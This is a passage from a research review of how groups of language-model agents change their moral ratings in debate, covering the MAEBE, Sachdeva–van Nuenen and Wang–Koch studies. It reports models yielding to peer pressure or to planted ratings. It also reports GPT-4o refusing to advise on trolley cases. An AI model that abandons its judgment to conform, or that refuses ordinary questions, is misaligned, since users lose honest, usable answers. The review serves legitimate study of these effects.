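However, a test of one group is a poor guide to how another will behave. Flint et al. found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn the models' preferences, and that these effects change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. GPT-4.1's shift on moral dilemmas may be an example, since it appeared only in groups larger than two. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only in pairs would have missed the shift and might have approved the model for groups of four.

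The number of possible groups also grows quickly. Six models can form 21 different pairs and 56 different groups of three, counting those that repeat a model. Assigning each agent one of three moral styles raises the number of pairs to 171, even without varying the speaking order or prompts. Developers can't test every combination, so they should test the exact group they plan to use and repeat the test whenever they replace a model or change the instructions.

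The test should include each member's solo ratings and the group's final ratings on the same dilemmas. It should also cover impersonal harm, harm that benefits nobody, and cases where following a rule has terrible results. If the test contained only footbridge-style dilemmas, a group with a deontologist might look safe because lower ratings would always count as an improvement. The other cases would show whether the group had returned to its members' original judgments or had become stricter about everything.

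## Whether the shift appears with other questions, wordings and models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the six-model experiment. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test by another team, asking six models, both alone and in groups, to rate statements about instrumental harm. Their paper, *MAEBE*, is named after their framework for comparing single models with groups, Multi-Agent Emergent Behavior Evaluation.

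### Ninety statements, alone and in groups

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. They rated the 90 statements of the Greatest Good Benchmark from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), 12 times each. Forty statements concern instrumental harm and 50 concern impartial beneficence. The groups had three arrangements:

- In a *same-model ring*, six copies of one model take turns in a shared chat for four rounds.
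- A *mixed ring* works the same way, but has one agent from each of the six models.
- In a *star*, six different models talk only to a supervisor, which summarises the others' answers and tries to bring everyone to a single rating. One version of the supervisor also tries to talk the agents out of their first answers.

Each agent gives a rating and one sentence of reasoning per round, so a ring produces 24 short messages. The dilemma discussions in the six-model experiment were much longer.

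The comparison with single models is better controlled than in the six-model experiment, because Erisken and colleagues gave the single models the same prompt as the groups. They told even a model working alone that it belonged to a group. In the prompt, they asked agents to develop their own answer and change it if another agent's reasoning was stronger, but didn't ask for a consensus.

The team compared solo answers with the opening answer in each ring, which an agent gives before reading any others. The two sets matched closely, with every p-value above 0.20, so later differences between rings and single models probably come from the exchange of messages.

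### Turning a statement around

Erisken and colleagues also wrote a second version of every statement, reversing both the statement and the rating scale. They call this *double inversion*. In the original version of statement 24, it is morally correct to cause people extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. In the reversed version, it is morally correct to let the millions suffer rather than run the experiment.

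On the reversed scale, 1 means strong agreement and 7 means strong disagreement. A model with a settled preference for one of the two options should give the same number both times, as the first two rows of the table show.

| View of statement 24 | Original version | Reversed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experiment is wrong and letting people suffer is right | Disagree = 2 | Agree = 2 |
| The experiment is right and letting people suffer is wrong | Agree = 6 | Disagree = 6 |
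| Both options are wrong | Disagree = 2 | Disagree = 6 |
| No settled view, but a habit of rejecting the first harm mentioned | Disagree = 2 | Disagree = 6 |

Most models' scores on instrumental harm changed a lot, sometimes crossing the neutral point of 4, and Erisken and colleagues call these preferences "surprisingly brittle". Scores on impartial beneficence changed less. Llama was the exception, as its harm scores were steady but its beneficence scores changed a lot.

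The team suspects that training against harmful answers makes models reject whichever harm they read first. It is less likely that the models misread the scale, because the reasons they gave followed the reversed logic. But Cheung and colleagues found that models lean toward "no" in other moral questions, which would produce the same jump from 2 to 6.

The jump can also come from a consistent moral view, since someone may think it wrong both to torture people for a painkiller and to let millions suffer. Statement 48 has a similar flaw. In the original version, people have a duty to share food equally with a stranger, and in the reversed version, they have a duty to put their own food supply first. Someone who thinks neither is a duty will disagree with both versions.

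The reversed answers were also less consistent. On the reversed harm statements, the answers of five single models varied more than the limit Marraffini and colleagues set for reliability. Erisken and colleagues kept the data because no model exceeded the limit by much.

Wording affects single models on the trolley cases too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the switch case because it refused to give advice. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of asking "Should I...?", all four models he tested converged on the utilitarian answer. On the footbridge case, reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian than the others but still often refused to answer or rejected pushing the man.

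A low solo score can therefore reflect caution about the question instead of a rule against harm. Double inversion could help test what discussion changes. If discussion made models more likely to agree with any statement, scores would rise on the original scale and fall on the reversed one. If it made them more likely to accept harm, scores would rise on both.

### Which way the groups moved

Erisken and colleagues compared final answers in same-model rings with solo answers across all 90 statements. The effect size *r* in the table ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1. The last column gives the share of relevant answers that a judge model classified as showing a change of position because of the other agents' views.

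| Model | Original wording | Reversed wording | "Peer pressure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | *r* = 0.04 (p < 0.01) | *r* = 0.00 (p = 0.96) | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | *r* = 0.00 (p = 0.89) | *r* = 0.09 (p < 0.01) | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | *r* = 0.12 (p < 0.01) | *r* = 0.02 (p = 0.05) | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | *r* = 0.02 (p = 0.07) | *r* = 0.08 (p < 0.01) | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *r* = 0.01 (p = 0.76) | *r* = 0.32 (p < 0.01) | 42.7% |
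| Qwen 2.5 7B | *r* = 0.01 (p = 0.51) | *r* = 0.04 (p < 0.01) | 10.1% |

With the original wording, only the Claude and Gemini rings differed significantly from the single models, and Claude's difference was tiny. The p-values are also too small, as in the six-model experiment, because the test treats the six agents in a ring as independent.

These figures can't confirm or refute a utilitarian shift, because they combine harm and beneficence. If a group approved less of harm and more of beneficence, the two changes would partly cancel out. Also, only 2,441 of 6,480 answers from the Llama rings were usable, partly because agents often said they had already agreed and had nothing left to discuss.

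Erisken and colleagues report that some groups, especially groups of DeepSeek and Llama, chose the ends of the rating scale more often than single models did, which is the opposite of a drift toward the middle. Single models usually rate instrumental harm low, so amplifying that view would move a group away from the utilitarian verdict.

The mixed rings offer better evidence of the shift's direction, because the team tested harm separately. It used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every solo answer with every group answer and counts how often one is higher, with ties counting as half. For the original harm statements, the published total equals 76% of all comparisons. The order of the table suggests that the solo answers were entered first. If so, 76% is the share of comparisons in which the solo answer was higher, which would mean that the mixed rings approved of harm less than the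 single models did.

This comparison contains a mistake, however. The table counts 12,571 solo answers to the original statements, but that is the total for both versions (6,239 original and 6,332 reversed). The team apparently compared solo answers to both versions with group answers to the original version alone, so part of the 76% could come from the wording.

This mistake does not change the direction of the result. In the most extreme case, where every solo answer to a reversed harm statement was higher than every group answer, the solo answers to the original statements would still have to be higher than the group answers in 50.4% of comparisons to reach the published total. In any less extreme case, the share would be larger. If the team entered the groups first, the direction would flip, but that would be hard to reconcile with the amplification the team describes.

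The mixed rings probably became less willing to accept harm, though by an unknown amount. Approval also fell in pairs of different models in the follow-up by Keshmirian and colleagues. With the reversed wording, mixed rings and single models gave almost the same harm ratings (p = 0.74).

### Changes attributed to other agents

The peer-pressure figures don't reliably show how far a group moved. Claude's agents often cited the others' views, yet their final answers to the original statements hardly differed from solo answers. Gemini's agents almost never cited the others' views but showed the largest difference. The judge model also counted phrases such as "others make a good point" as signs of peer pressure, though an agent persuaded by a good argument would use the same words.

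When the supervisor tried to change the agents' answers, the peer-pressure share rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. Simple deference to the supervisor stayed at 0.3%. But the supervisor was told to make every agent change its answer and still have them converge, so a rise in talk of agreement is not surprising.

One printed star discussion concerns the duty to share food with a stranger. In the first round, the agents settled on a rating of 4. Llama opened the second round with a 5 while still arguing that putting one's own survival first could be justified. Other agents followed, and the discussion ended at 5. As in the wartime conversation, the rating rose without a clear new reason, but here a higher rating meant more support for impartial beneficence rather than for harm.

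### Blame in everyday conflicts

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had pairs of models debate 1,000 conflicts, such as arguments between roommates or relatives, for up to four rounds. The models chose among five verdicts, including that the person who wrote about the conflict was at fault, that the writer was not at fault, and that everyone was at fault. These conflicts rarely involve sacrificing anyone, but they are useful for studying when a model gives up its verdict.

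The table covers debates in which both models answered at the same time. Many ended immediately because the models agreed, so the last column counts only conflicts on which they initially disagreed.

| Pair | Model | Changed its verdict, all conflicts | Changed its verdict after disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 9% |
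| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 34.1% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini | 33.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-4.1 seems to change its verdict very rarely here, but it behaved very differently when the models took turns. When Claude answered first, GPT-4.1 agreed often enough to end nearly 90% of debates in the first round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. The two had agreed on 66% of conflicts when neither could see the other's answer, so Claude apparently disagreed more often after seeing GPT-4.1's verdict.

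Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a regression. Leaving out the terms for each model's and each conflict's usual verdicts, the score of a possible verdict is:

score = inertia × (1 if the model chose it last round) + *a* × (times chosen in earlier rounds) + *b* × (times already chosen this round)

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. For GPT-4.1, *b* corresponds to an odds ratio of 9.2, so one earlier vote for a verdict in the same round would raise a 30% chance of choosing that verdict to about 80%. The same vote would raise it to 69% for Gemini and to only 31% for Claude. GPT-4.1 also had the highest inertia, so it copied others when forming a verdict but then kept that verdict.

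This may help explain why GPT-4.1 shifted least on sacrificial dilemmas and not at all in pairs. If the second copy mostly adopts the first copy's rating, and neither changes it later, the pair will stay close to the solo rating. Having the copies answer the dilemmas simultaneously would test this.

The instructions also affected how often the models changed their verdicts. By default, the models had to put the correct verdict first and not change sides merely to agree. When the prompt gave consensus equal weight, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not reach agreement more often. The six-model experiment also included a request for consensus.

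Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty, such as consent and personal boundaries. GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy and understanding from Claude. Respect for boundaries is closer to a right than to maximising welfare, so its spread is not evidence of a utilitarian shift. The value labels are rough, since a model assigned them and its choices overlapped only moderately with a human judge's.

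The verdict that gained support depended on the models and the order in which they spoke. Before any debate, GPT-4.1 found the writer not at fault in about 80% of conflicts, far more often than the other models did. In three-way debates with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the group reached that verdict in more than 70% of cases. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The leniency came from GPT-4.1's opening view and its place in the order rather than from discussion itself.

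Two open models varied just as much. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely changed its verdict and tended to avoid verdicts that others had already given in the same round. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of conflicts, yet it failed to reach agreement roughly twice as often as the 70B version.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studies how agents' positions become more alike, using 100 everyday conflicts on which human readers almost all agree. One of its measures checks whether the group's majority matches the underlying model's solo answer. Another, the Brier score, also reflects how the vote splits. If the solo answer is "yes" and three of four agents say "yes", the majority matches, but the Brier score is (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, whereas it would be 0 if all four said "yes". On sacrificial dilemmas, the Brier score could detect a shift too small to change the majority verdict.

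### Medical panels and a simulated jury

Two studies have simulated groups that ration medical care. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) used ADEPT, the system of debating personas, to stage two debates about how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3, discussed four policies and then voted in secret. In the second debate, a deontologist and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist.

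Both panels chose to rank patients by their prospects and break ties with a weighted lottery. They avoided the policies that let doctors take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another with better prospects, which are the closest of the four policies to a personal dilemma. But Zohny compared the two panels with each other, not with a single model, so the debates don't measure a group shift. With only one debate per panel, chance could also explain why the four personas in both debates ended the second with different positions from the first.

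*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports debates between two agents about sharing scarce care among eight patients, repeated for 50 sets of patients. One agent objected that the other's plan denied patients nursing care, and the other objected to a denial of intensive care. Their joint plan differed from what either would have proposed. These debates are weak evidence of whether agents would harm one person to help several.

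In the legal domain, *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) restages a famous jury film with agents as the twelve jurors. It concludes that a model's flexibility, rather than its capability, determines how closely the agents' persuasion resembles that of people. However, a jury decides whether someone is guilty, not whether harming an innocent person is acceptable.

### Newer models facing disagreement

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested the most recent models. Its group test used seven models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, and 78 moral dilemmas, including trolley problems. Each model judged a dilemma on a 7-point scale, read arguments from three other copies of itself that the researchers had told to support or oppose its position, and then judged the dilemma again.

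The measure was the change in a model's probability of giving its initial answer. With two opponents and one supporter, this probability rose for the five more capable models. With three opponents, it fell by 0.38 for GPT-5.4, 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Qwen-3.7-Max, but rose for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Wang and Koch conclude that more capable models are more independent. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this well, since it yielded to three opponents about as much as the much weaker Phi-4 (0.36) and Qwen 2.5 7B (0.39). Some of the reported gains in confidence also look too large. With one supporter, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.39 on average, but even the least confident model started near 0.69 and so could gain at most about 0.31. Wang and Koch may have measured starting confidence differently in the group test.

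Another of their experiments, in which they gave a model a rating it had not chosen and varied who had supposedly given it, is relevant to self-debate. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted rating over its real first choice in 91% of trials when the rating was supposedly its own, compared with 44% when it was supposedly the user's and 17% when it was supposedly another AI's. For GPT-5.4, the rates for its own supposed rating and another AI's differed by only 5 points.

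If the same holds in longer exchanges, attributing a message to another agent should make the message less influential. The mere presence of a second speaker would then probably not explain why discussion raised ratings and self-debate reportedly did not.

None of these results shows whether verdicts became more utilitarian, because the two ends of the scale stood for whichever options a dilemma offered. Wang and Koch could find this out from their data by marking which option in each dilemma sacrifices someone for a better outcome. No published study appears to have tested for the utilitarian shift in the frontier models of autumn 2026.

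### Group studies compared

| Study | Models | Task | Direction of shift | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ | Sacrificial dilemmas | Utilitarian on personal dilemmas, none on impersonal ones; reversed in pairs of different models | Solo ratings, private reflections, self-debate |
| Erisken and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 | Statements about harm and beneficence | Probably less approval of harm in mixed rings; unclear in same-model rings | Same prompt for single models and groups, shuffled order, reversed wording |
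| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.1 | Blame in everyday conflicts | Depends on the models and their order; not a test of sacrifice | Simultaneous and sequential turns, varied order and prompts |
| *The Deliberative Illusion* | Agents sharing an underlying model | Everyday conflicts with clear human agreement | Not a test of sacrifice | Underlying model's solo answer |
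| Geng and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B | Debates on moral dilemmas and safety | Away from the original position; not sorted by moral theory | Answers before and after |
| Zohny | o3 | Ventilator rationing | Not measured; both panels chose the same policy | Two personas replaced, four kept |
| *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* | Agents with assigned ethical views | Rationing care among eight patients | Joint plan unlike either agent's own | 50 sets of patients, six combinations of views |
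| *12 Angry AI Agents* | Agents playing twelve film jurors | Verdict in a murder trial | Not a test of sacrifice | Comparison with the film |
| Wang and Koch | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 | Varied moral dilemmas | Measured as yielding or resisting; not sorted by moral theory | Initial judgment, varied number of supporters and opponents |
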